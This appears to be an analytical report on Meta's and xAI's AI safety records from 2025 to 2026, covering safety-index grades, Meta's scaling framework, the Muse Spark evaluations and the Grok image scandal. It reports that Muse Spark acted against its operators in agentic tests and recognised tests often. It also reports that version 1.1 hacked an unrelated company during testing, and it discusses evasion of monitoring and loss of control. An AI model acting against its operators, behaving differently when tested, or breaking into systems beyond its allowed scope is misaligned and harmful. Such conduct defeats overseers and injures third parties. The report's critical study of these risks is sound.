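| Risk assessment | D (1.00) | F (0) | D |
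| Current harms | D+ (1.65) | D+ (1.50) | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ (1.50) | D+ (1.50) | D+ |
| Existential safety | F (0.33) | F (0.23) | F |
| Governance and accountability | D- (0.85) | C- (1.85) | D |
| Information sharing | D (1.00) | C+ (2.30) | C |
| Overall | D (1.06) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) |

In July xAI was ahead of Meta only because of its scores for governance and information sharing. Reviewers gave xAI credit for Musk's support for SB 1047 and marked Meta down for lobbying against regulation and retaliating against employees who had raised concerns. They also noted that xAI was a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit, but they saw no sign that this had improved its safety governance. 80,000 Hours lists a CNBC report that xAI had secretly given up that status, so the reviewers may have been relying on outdated information.

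xAI got credit for information sharing because it answered the institute's survey and published its system prompts. It had put the prompts on GitHub as a remedy for Grok's "white genocide" replies in May, so that incident may have helped its grade. The July incident, two weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, showed that the published prompts were incomplete.

The posts might not have changed the ranking even if reviewers had counted them. If xAI had received the highest possible F for current harms, its overall score would have fallen to about 1.10, still slightly above Meta's. A zero in that category would have lowered the overall score to 0.98, below Meta's.

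The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence for its December edition until 8 November, so the period covered both the MechaHitler posts in July and the Grok 4 report. xAI's grade for current harms dropped to an F. How much the posts contributed is unclear, because the seven indicators in that domain still didn't include incidents, but reviewers could have had the posts in mind. One indicator covered privacy, where the leak of users' conversations in August may have counted against xAI. In its recommendations to xAI, the institute asked for more testing before release than Grok 4 had received, but didn't mention the posts.

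xAI stayed in fourth place largely because its risk assessment grade rose from an F to a D. The institute noted that the company had shared more about its tests, which by then included those in the Grok 4 report. The improvement added at least 0.17 points to xAI's overall score, while the F for current harms took away between 0.13 and 0.25. In the index, a short safety report published six weeks late was worth about as much as everything that had gone wrong in that domain since July.

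## Meta from the rejected EU code to closed models, mid-2025 to December 2026

Meta got a D in both 2025 editions of the AI Safety Index, with nearly the same score. Between the two, Meta refused to sign the EU's code for AI developers, and the press published internal rules that let its chatbots have romantic conversations with children. Zuckerberg also put new people in charge of AI, but their first safety framework and first major model did not appear until April 2026.

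### The EU code

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed all of it. On 18 July Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign. He wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also cited a letter from more than 40 large European companies asking the Commission to delay the Act, and agreed with them that overregulation would hold back frontier models in Europe and the businesses that build on them.

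xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright rules an overreach and said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation.

Kaplan did not say which measures went beyond the law, so his main objection is hard to assess. xAI's decision also weakens the objection by showing that a company could reject the copyright rules and still accept the safety chapter. Kaplan gave no separate reason for refusing that chapter.

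Meta still has to obey the AI Act, and because it did not sign the code, it has to show compliance some other way. Publishing its models' weights would not change that. The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most powerful models.

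The refusal cannot explain Meta's D in July 2025, because the Future of Life Institute published that edition the day before Kaplan's post. Meta's weakest domains then were existential safety and governance. The refusal probably had little effect on later editions either. In 2026 the institute listed the code as one of ten indicators for information sharing. If reviewers had weighted the ten equally, going from the worst possible mark on this indicator to the best would have raised the overall score by about 0.07 points.

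### Chatbot rules and internal critics

In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a Meta document of more than 200 pages for staff and contractors on what its chatbots could say. The document allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages about children erroneous, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Later that month Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers.

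This failure came from a rule that Meta staff had written down and several departments had approved. More testing would not have helped, because a chatbot that flirted with a child would have complied with it. By contrast, when Grok made antisemitic posts a month earlier, xAI could plausibly say that it had never wanted Grok to praise Hitler.

Meta also clashed with several former employees. In March 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published *Careless People*, a memoir that criticised the company's leaders. Meta invoked a non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement, and an arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. In September Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta, alleging that it had fired him for reporting serious security failings. Meta said it had fired him for poor performance. That same week,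 former researchers told a Senate subcommittee that Meta had suppressed research on harm to children in virtual reality, which Meta denied.

None of these disputes was mainly about frontier AI. But outsiders depend on employees to tell them whether a company follows its own safety framework, and a safety researcher who left Meta with a clause like Wynn-Williams's would have good reason to keep quiet.

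### New leaders

Zuckerberg rebuilt Meta's AI division after Llama 4, released in April 2025, fell behind competitors' models. In June Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Wang became chief AI officer and head of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Wang took the dangers of advanced AI more seriously than LeCun did. In March 2025 he had published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They treated superintelligence as a national security threat and drew on the history of nuclear deterrence for ways to manage it.

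In a short letter titled "Personal Superintelligence", published on 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A year earlier he had argued that open models would be safer than closed ones. He probably had commercial reasons for the change as well. In 2024 he had said that Meta didn't depend on selling access to its models, but by July 2026 Meta was offering a Muse model to outside developers through its own servers.

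LeCun announced in November that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company. His dismissals of catastrophic risk had counted against Meta in 2024. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers had noticed a change in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI since the reshuffle.

### How the 2026 framework works

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the 2025 framework on 7 April 2026, the same week Meta released Muse Spark. It covers the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. For weapons and cyberattacks, Meta still starts from outcomes it wants to prevent. One such outcome is an AI that can find and exploit flaws in popular software that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find.

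Meta took a different approach to loss of control because it did not think it could foresee all the disasters that might follow. It looks instead for the failure of two means of control it has today. The first is judging a model's safety before release. Meta could lose this if AI sped up research so much that staff could not test new abilities in time, or if a model behaved well only when it recognised a test. The second is monitoring a model in use, which Meta could lose if the model disabled the monitoring or learned to evade it.

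For each frontier model, the process has six steps:

1. Staff predict what the model will be able to do by comparing it with similar models. They also hold workshops with experts to look for new threats.
2. They test the model without its safeguards. If Meta might publish the weights, they also train the model further on dangerous subjects, to estimate how capable someone else could make it.
3. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign the model a risk level based on these results.
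4. Staff add safeguards and attack them in ways that suit the planned release. For a closed model they try jailbreaks. For an open one they also consider attackers who can retrain it.
5. They assess the residual risk, usually by working through the threat scenarios again with the safeguards in place. Meta can release the model only if this risk is "moderate or lower".
6. The chief AI officer or the director approves the release, or asks for more tests or safeguards.

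The risk levels keep their 2025 names, but Meta changed what it must do at each one.

| Level | What the model could do without safeguards | Measure in 2025 | Measure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Substantially contribute to a threat scenario through further development alone, or uniquely enable one after release, with a risk that Meta cannot mitigate | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
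| High | Substantially contribute to a threat scenario after release | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Release | Deploy |

Meta gives some numbers this time. For cyberattacks, staff begin with simple hacking challenges and allow the model ten attempts at each. If its success rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta treats the model as high-risk until staff have tested it on harder, more realistic attacks. This threshold is easy to reach, because a model that solves a challenge on only 13% of attempts has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰).

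The example limits for safeguards are much looser. On BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons, Meta would accept a model that refused or answered safely 80% of the time, or 40% of the time under typical attacks using known jailbreaks. This allows unsafe answers to one question in five, or three in five under attack, while xAI's limit for its own restricted questions was one in 20. The question sets differ, and Meta may demand more of a more dangerous model, but it is hard to see how 40% could amount to the "reliable refusal" that the framework requires.

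### What Meta strengthened and where it retreated

The new framework fixes several weaknesses of the old one. It covers loss of control, and its main test is now whether the model would be a material factor. This replaces the "uniquely enable" test, although the old wording remains in one part of the definition of critical risk. The framework applies to any model that is likely to be more capable than Meta's earlier ones in an area of risk, or that Meta trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

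Meta also promised to publish a safety report for every frontier model, to assess the risks of models it uses internally, and to publish a "model spec" describing how it wants its models to behave. Judging by the Future of Life Institute's findings, it had not published the spec by June 2026.

The framework identifies the people who make safety decisions, which the 2025 version did not. But the chief AI officer, Wang, is also responsible for building competitive models, and nobody outside the company can block a release. Employees who believe Meta has broken the framework can report it anonymously, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. Every report ultimately goes to Wang, the director and an internal governance team, even if it concerns a model Wang approved.

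The Future of Life Institute lists Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. Some of them made the promise depend on what competitors do. Meta's listed changes don't mention competitors, but they replace "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical level.

The practical difference is smaller than the new label suggests. Meta still says it will stop developing a critical model until it has safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Under the old framework, it could already lower a model's rating if it found a barrier that would prevent the catastrophe. But Meta gave up a plain commitment that outsiders could hold it to. The table of thresholds now allows development when risks are "within acceptable levels", which is vaguer than the main text, and the people who want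 to finish the model decide what is acceptable.

### The Muse Spark safety report

Muse Spark was Meta's first large test of the framework. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April 2026, nearly three weeks after the model's release. In the framework, Meta had promised reports "in a timely manner" but set no deadline. Meta was faster than xAI, which took six weeks to publish a seven-page report on Grok 4, and Meta's report runs to more than 150 pages. But for those three weeks, people were using a model that Meta had judged would be dangerous without safeguards, and nobody outside the company could check whether the safeguards were good enough.

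Meta concluded that, without safeguards, Muse Spark probably reached the high level for chemical and biological risks. On the practical virology test that xAI also used, Muse Spark scored 49.7%, more than twice the human expert average. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 49.5% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.9%. Meta also tested how well models could help with the steps that usually hold back an attacker. Muse Spark scored 66.7% for chemical threats and 50% for biological ones, while the best of three unnamed open models scored 53.3% and 56.3%.

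Under the 2025 framework, Meta could have argued that Muse Spark did not uniquely enable anything, since attackers could already download an open model that was about as helpful. Under the new standard, Meta rated the model high anyway and added safeguards.

With those safeguards, Muse Spark refused 98.0% of the BioTIER questions and 99.4% of a set about chemical agents. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95.4% and 97.6%, and GPT-5.4 refused 75.4% and 88.4%. Meta ran the refusal tests on its deployed system, which includes filters outside the model, so the comparison may favour Muse Spark. Meta also keeps some safeguards secret so that attackers cannot plan around them. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders have to trust Meta's conclusion that the residual risk is moderate or lower.

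Muse Spark did worse in other areas. It was easier to jailbreak than Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 when an attacker adapted over several messages. It also scored 47.7% on Agentic Misalignment, a test of whether a model with control of tools will act against its operators, for example to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored zero. Muse Spark's score was just under the framework's example limit of 50%. Meta published that limit in the week it released the model and may well have known the score when it chose the limit.

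Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. If a model can detect when it is being tested, good results may not predict how it will behave in use. The framework treats this as a possible route to loss of control.

Meta investigated and found signs that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations. None of the three measured dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to release the model. These three evaluations mostly used public test materials, which Muse Spark may have seen in training. On Meta's private tests of dangerous capabilities, the model almost never mentioned being tested.

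This is fairly reassuring about Muse Spark, which was not very good at pursuing a hidden goal alongside its assigned task. The method is less reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and Meta concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole set of results look credible.

### Version 1.1 and a real break-in

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, covers an updated model that Meta also offered to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. The model had improved so much at hacking that Meta could no longer rule out a high level of cyberattack risk before safeguards. Meta again found that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

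| What Meta tested | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical virology questions answered correctly | 49.7% | 52.0% |
| Dangerous biology questions refused (BioTIER) | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Hacking challenges solved on the first attempt (Cybench) | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Longer, more realistic cyberattacks completed (CyScenarioBench) | 0% | 0.5% |
| Attempts to hijack the model through its tools that succeeded (AgentDojo) | 11.9% | 0.7% |
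| Acting against its operators (Agentic Misalignment) | 47.7% | 1.1% |

Version 1.1 behaved much better in Meta's tests, and it was still weak at long attacks. GPT-5.5 completed 26% of the CyScenarioBench attacks, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%.

Less than a month later, the public learned that the model had broken into a real company. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites people familiar with the matter who said version 1.1 had got into the company's internal systems and changed them. Meta was testing the model's hacking skills with an outside firm, Irregular, in an environment that a setup error had left connected to the internet.

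The best source on the break-in is Meta, which disclosed it on 5 August and confirmed it to Fortune (2026). Sources disagree on whether Meta named the model. SiliconANGLE's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) says Meta did not, and credits The Information with naming it. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) attributes the name to Meta's own disclosure. The office also asks how well Meta isolates its models during tests, how it detects unusual behaviour, and who can authorise testing with weaker safeguards.

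Fortune reported similar incidents at two other companies. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's had hacked three organisations during internal evaluations. Irregular had left the connection open by mistake, so Muse Spark did not have to break out of its test environment. But it attacked a company unrelated to the test and succeeded, even though Meta's benchmarks had suggested that it was poor at realistic attacks. A benchmark score of 0.5% is little reassurance if some real companies are much easier to break into than the benchmark's targets.

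The incident also exposed a gap in Meta's framework, which lists losing the ability to contain a model as an "emerging" concern but does not yet set thresholds for it. Meta did promise to update a model's safety report after a major incident, and a break-in at another company should count as one.

### Why reviewers gave Meta a D+

The July 2026 AI Safety Index used evidence gathered up to 3 June, so Meta's score of 1.32 and fourth place reflect neither version 1.1 nor the break-in. The reviewers had the new framework and could have seen the first Muse Spark report.

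Meta's best grade was a C- for safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers praised its "strong threat modeling" and its more detailed account of risks. They gave it a D+ for risk assessment, noting that it had run more internal and external tests, but none for manipulation. Meta also pays people who find flaws in its systems, including flaws relevant to catastrophic risks. Reviewers welcomed its new interest in frontier risks but gave it an F for existential safety, as they did five other companies.

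The institute complained that the framework narrows which risks count, leaves "thresholds undisclosed", and gives the board no power over releases. It also recommended that Meta set up audits of whether it follows the framework. The institute is right about the board and audits, because Meta gives the board only general oversight of compliance and leaves reviews of risk management to an internal team.

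The complaint about thresholds is only partly fair, because Meta does publish numbers for hacking challenges and refusals. But it gives none for how much biological or chemical skill makes a model high-risk, and one reviewer called those risks the framework's weak point. Meta had just rated Muse Spark high-risk in this area, and readers of the framework cannot tell how far the model exceeded the threshold.

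Meta also got a D+ in governance. Reviewers found its whistleblower policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for "actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement", almost certainly the one with Wynn-Williams, and for other attempts to suppress dissent. Meta got another D+ for information sharing, where reviewers criticised its weak disclosure and its opposition to safety regulation.

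Reviewers gave Meta a D- for current harms and raised incidents involving sexual companion chatbots. One called the company "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding, which appears to come from a New Mexico case about Facebook and Instagram. OECD's *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, records that a New Mexico court ordered Meta in August to pay $567 million and change how its platforms operate.

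Harm to children on a social network is serious, but it is weak evidence of how Meta would handle a model that could help make a biological weapon. It is more relevant to whether Meta's leaders act on warnings about their own products. It also did not decide Meta's overall grade. Meta's grade for current harms fell from the D+ it received in December, which lowered its overall score by between 0.05 and 0.17 points. Without that fall, Meta would have scored at most 1.49 overall, which is still a D+.

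### Open weights again, and a report still to come

Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April but did not give up on open models. Constantin reported that when Meta released version 1.3 in September, it still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 and had not decided whether to publish those of 1.3. Meta published the version 1.2 weights on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this model is version 1.2.

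Meta kept its strongest model closed. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) notes that Muse Spark Open was only the second open model in the series, after the much smaller Glimmer, and that Meta ranked it below Muse Wonder, released three days earlier. Meta now appears to publish models somewhat behind its best, which fits Zuckerberg's promise to be careful.

Releasing Muse Spark Open is still a much riskier decision than publishing Llama 2 was. Meta could not rule out that version 1.1, without safeguards, reached the high level for chemical and biological risks, and it reached the same conclusion about Muse Wonder. Version 1.2 came between them, so it probably has similar abilities. Under the framework, Meta can release such a model openly only if its safeguards hold up against people who retrain it. Hossain and colleagues found no open model whose refusals survived every such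 attack. On the day Muse Spark Open was released, PyTorch announced support for training it further, which is useful both to honest developers and to anyone who wants to remove its refusals.

A user would not need a data centre to run the model, either. Meta advertises that it runs on Apple's desktop computers, and AiSeek cites Apple's figures for a set of four. In 2024, NTIA thought the largest open models would be easier to police because people would mostly run them in commercial data centres.

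Meta could justify the release by showing that it had removed dangerous knowledge from the published version, or that version 1.2 is less capable in biology than the models immediately before and after it. That evidence belongs in the model's safety report, which the framework requires Meta to update promptly if a change in circumstances materially alters the risk assessment. The framework lists a move from closed to open release as an example of such a change.

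Meta's new AI agent, also called Muse, raised more ordinary security concerns. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported a flaw that could have let a user get out of the sealed-off computer the agent runs on and reach sensitive internal databases. Meta fixed it just before launch. According to Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026), Meta strengthened its warning to users after the discovery of a vulnerability it had initially rated at its third-highest severity level.

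Meta released Muse Wonder with a model card but no full safety report. The card covers the framework's three areas of risk and rates the residual risk in each as moderate or lower (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*). Meta called Muse Wonder its "most aligned model to date" and said a full report with more safety evaluations would be available "soon". As with the first Muse Spark, people could use the model before they could read the evidence for Meta's claim about alignment.

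## xAI from the sexual-image scandal to a failing grade, December 2025 to December 2026

In December 2025 xAI ranked fourth in the AI Safety Index, two places above Meta. Later that month, people on X were using Grok to undress strangers in photographs, and by July 2026 xAI had an F. The scandal directly explains less than a quarter of the fall in xAI's score, although it is the best-known reason for the grade.

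### Editing photographs on X

On 29 December, X offered users a new feature that let them have Grok alter real photographs to remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis or pose them in sexual positions, Newswav reported. New Mexico later described a typical case in a complaint quoted in MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026). A woman posts a photo of herself or her child, another user replies "@Grok put her in a transparent bikini", and Grok publicly posts what looks like a real nude photo. The state alleges that Grok did this "no matter how young that individual is".

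xAI had far more control over this tool than Meta has over a model that people have downloaded. It ran Grok on its own servers and could change or switch off the feature at any time. Grok was posting the images in public, and xAI had promised in May 2025 to monitor its replies around the clock.

The danger was also well known. Kapoor and colleagues had warned in 2024 about fake sexual images made with open models. xAI put a similar ability into a social network, where users could make such images by replying to a stranger's photograph.

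### How many images Grok made

The most widely cited figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the images that Grok produced on X over 11 days from 29 December. With the help of AI software, it classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Grok made about 4.6 million images in that time, so CCDH estimated that about 3 million were sexualised. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, The New York Times (2026) reported, which scales up to more than 23,000 over the 11 days. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the rates as 190 sexualised images a minute and one of a child every 41 seconds.

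With a random sample of this size, the estimate of 3 million should be within about 30,000 of the true total 19 times out of 20. The estimate for children is proportionally less precise, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, because it is based on only 101 images.

Classification errors could matter more. If CCDH had wrongly flagged one in 400 of the other images as sexualised pictures of children, about half of the 101 would be mistakes. It could also have missed some images that it should have flagged. The figure of 23,000 therefore depends on how carefully CCDH checked the images it flagged.

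The 3 million figure is also not a count of victims. CCDH sampled from all the images Grok made, not only edits of real photographs, and did not assess whether the people shown had consented, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* pointed out. Some users may have been editing pictures of themselves.

A separate analysis by The New York Times supports the general scale. The newspaper used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January, and another to judge whether they were sexual. Its staff then checked a selection by hand. The Decoder, citing the newspaper and CCDH, reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. CCDH's own estimate for women over the 11 days was almost 2 million. Even if both counts are far too high, Grok produced a very large number of such images.

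In January Musk denied knowing of any "naked underage images" made with Grok and put their number at "literally zero". CCDH counted sexualised images of children, which need not show nudity, so its findings don't strictly contradict him. But if its count is even roughly right, his denial was narrow.

### What xAI restricted, and when

xAI tightened the tool in stages. On 9 January it limited the feature to paying users. On 14 January it added technical barriers to stop people from undressing anyone in a photograph. Particle.news lists the rules that went with them: xAI banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes and blocked the feature in places where it was illegal.

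The limit to paying users may have deterred some people, because a company can identify a paying customer more easily, but customers could still make the images. Virginia later argued in court that the limit "simply made that generation profitable". The barriers of 14 January were a more serious measure, but Engadget reported later that month that the standalone Grok app could apparently still undress real people.

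xAI had little technical excuse for the delay. In July 2025, it switched off Grok's text replies on X within 16 hours of the update that led to Grok's antisemitic posts. It could have done the same with image editing in January while it built better filters. Instead, it left the tool open to everyone for 11 days, then to paying customers for five more days before adding the barriers.

### Governments respond

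Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, and other countries opened or widened investigations, according to KSL's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. The EU began investigating X.

In the United States, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in mid-January. On 16 January he ordered xAI to immediately stop creating and distributing the images (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). A week later, 35 attorneys general sent the company a joint letter. According to the Illinois Attorney General, they asked how xAI would prevent Grok from producing such images and how it would remove the existing ones. They also wanted users to be able to decide whether Grok could edit their pictures. The signatories came from conservative states such as Idaho and Kansas as well as from Illinois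 and New York, so the complaint did not come only from Musk's political opponents.

Private lawsuits followed, including an expanded class action that Michigan Public (2026) reported on in July. One plaintiff, a woman in her 20s in Wyoming, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images. The plaintiffs also allege that xAI failed to report suspected abuse material adequately to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as US law requires. That would be a different kind of failure from a weak filter, because reporting suspected abuse is a routine duty for internet companies and doesn't depend on anticipating what users will do.

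On 14 July xAI sued a user, alleging that he had broken its terms of service by turning ordinary photographs into child sexual abuse material. The suit was one of the first of its kind by a technology company, according to Maruf in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*. Such suits may deter others, but a company can file them only after someone has made the images.

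### The suits by Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and xAI on 23 November 2026 under their consumer-protection laws. The suits call xAI by its newest name, SpaceX Super Intelligence. Virginia makes several allegations:

- xAI removed safeguards that were standard in the industry and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity.
- Musk led the decision to set Grok apart through sexual content, which the company expected to bring in users and profits.
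- In its published system prompt, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage.
- X misled the public in January about its new limits, because people could still make the images through Grok's app and website.
- The companies were slow to act when users openly traded prompts for getting around the limits that did exist.

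New Mexico sued on 1 December and named Musk personally as a defendant. It alleges that he and xAI released Grok without adequate safeguards despite repeated warnings from employees, testers and users. The Express Tribune's *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026), which is about New Mexico despite its headline, reports that the state also accuses the companies of failing to enforce age checks and training Grok on children's photos and personal data. The state wants a permanent injunction, the profits from the conduct, and $5,000 for each wilful violation.

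No court has yet tested these claims. Outsiders can check the allegation about the system prompt against what xAI published, but the allegation about Musk's strategy, reported in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), depends on what executives knew and intended. So does New Mexico's allegation about ignored warnings, which would be the most damaging to xAI's safety record if the state proves it.

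The suits also add less independent evidence than their number suggests. KSL noted that Virginia and Oregon draw heavily on journalists' investigations. Virginia's complaint also relies on CCDH's estimate (O'Shei, 2026, *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok*), so it does not corroborate that estimate. Internal documents could settle much of the dispute if the cases get far enough for the states to obtain them.

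xAI responded to the November suits by calling sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and saying that neither it nor explicit images of real people made without their consent had any place in Grok. It said that it had quickly tightened its protections after "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it closes in on offenders through action on their accounts and reports to the police. This is a fair description of people who look for jailbreaks. It is a poor description of the first 11 days, when users could apparently get such images by asking for them in plain words.

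xAI could have allowed adult content while blocking sexual edits of uploaded photographs of people, and it announced a block close to this on 14 January. Musk's wish for a less restrained chatbot therefore doesn't explain the failure either.

The scandal also fell outside the catastrophic risks that xAI's safety framework mainly addressed. A company could follow such a policy fully and still release this tool. But the same organisation decides how carefully to test an image editor and how carefully to check whether a model will help with weapons, so its conduct with one is some evidence about the other.

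### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, an early hire who joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court on 9 June 2026. Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and Kim's supervisor, defied Musk's instructions and rejected the safety mechanisms Kim proposed. According to the complaint, Ba abruptly fired Kim in September 2025, just before a presentation on AI safety to the company's leaders.

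Kim says he repeatedly warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", ranging from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He probably emphasizes unlawful acts because California protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal conduct. He can win without proving that Grok was dangerous, so a victory would show that xAI punished him for raising concerns, but not that the concerns were right.

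xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the suit, according to Claims Journal. Kim has an interest in the outcome, since he is seeking damages, and he filed three days before SpaceX's planned stock-market listing, when bad publicity would hurt most. A week earlier the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with AI's catastrophic risks, had announced him as its president. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, had been xAI's own safety adviser, so Kim's new employer knows the company well and is not an obvious enemy of it.

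xAI's public conduct in 2025 is consistent with Kim's account. In the months before Kim lost his job, the company missed its own deadline for a safety framework, released Grok 4 without a safety report and exceeded its new limit on dishonesty within about a week. None of this proves that Ba was responsible or that he fired Kim for complaining. But if Kim's account is true, he was fired only a month after xAI published a framework promising to protect employees who report problems.

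In Kim's account, Musk wanted safety testing and a subordinate defied him, while Virginia alleges that Musk chose weak safeguards for commercial reasons. Both could be right, because Kim left three months before the image-editing feature appeared, and Musk may care more about weapons and loss of control than about sexual images. Both accounts reflect badly on the company's chain of command, because either Musk wanted the risk, or his safety instructions had no effect and nobody noticed or corrected it.

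### The safety team

By its own account, xAI did not yet have a safety team in 2024. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" and made building one its first recommendation to the company.

This finding describes what outsiders can see. Nine of the 35 questions in the institute's survey concerned safety practices, frameworks and teams, and xAI did not return the survey. xAI evidently runs dangerous-capability evaluations and maintains filters, so it must have some safety staff. Reviewers could not tell how many there are, what authority they have, or whether they can delay a release. xAI could have answered these questions in a few sentences, and a company with a strong team would have had good reason to do so.

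### What SB 53 requires of xAI

xAI replaced its August 2025 framework at the end of December, just before SB 53 took effect in California on 1 January 2026. The Future of Life Institute links the new and fuller frameworks from xAI and four other companies to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an old one. The report must summarise how the developer assessed catastrophic risks under its framework, what it found, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to comply with the framework. New York and Illinois have passed laws with similar provisions. If SB 53 had been in force in July 2025, xAI would probably have broken it by publishing its report on Grok 4 six weeks after releasing the model.

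The law is much weaker on what the framework must contain. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but only if the framework includes a promise the developer could break. A company faces less risk of a fine if it writes "may" where another writes "will", or sets a threshold without saying what happens when a model crosses it.

xAI's framework has this weakness, in the reviewers' judgment. They credited it with "some useful threat modeling" and with thresholds for identifying risks. But they found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release, and they called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also found no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body.

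The history of xAI's earlier limits supports them. In August 2025 xAI made release depend on meeting its limit on dishonesty, but it then released Grok Code Fast 1, which was well over the limit. Either nobody was responsible for enforcing it, or whoever was responsible chose not to. A numerical limit restrains a company only if a particular person has to apply it and someone else can find out whether they did. In its first draft, in February 2025, xAI had planned to name an owner for each major risk. Meta's 2026 framework, despite its faults, names the two officials who decide.

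### What xAI tested on Grok 4.1

The institute graded xAI's risk assessment mainly on the safety report for Grok 4.1, dated 17 November 2025, so the grade reflects testing from before the image scandal and does not cover later Grok models. It graded Meta on Muse Spark, which came out in April 2026.

xAI tested Grok 4.1 for what its framework calls abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that can serve good or harmful ends. The Future of Life Institute summarises the results in its grading sheets:

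| Area | What xAI tested | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | General knowledge, faulty laboratory protocols, scientific papers, genetic cloning, dual-use chemistry | Broadly similar to Grok 4 |
| Cyberattacks | A knowledge test and a set of hacking challenges | Similar to other frontier models, well below human experts |
| Deception and manipulation | Lying under pressure (MASK) and flattery of users | Worse than before on both |
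| AI research and development | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |

xAI deserves credit for removing the model's safeguards before testing its dual-use capabilities. Otherwise, a refusal could have hidden what the model knew. It also chose biology as its main concern because of the potential scale of harm, a choice that other developers share.

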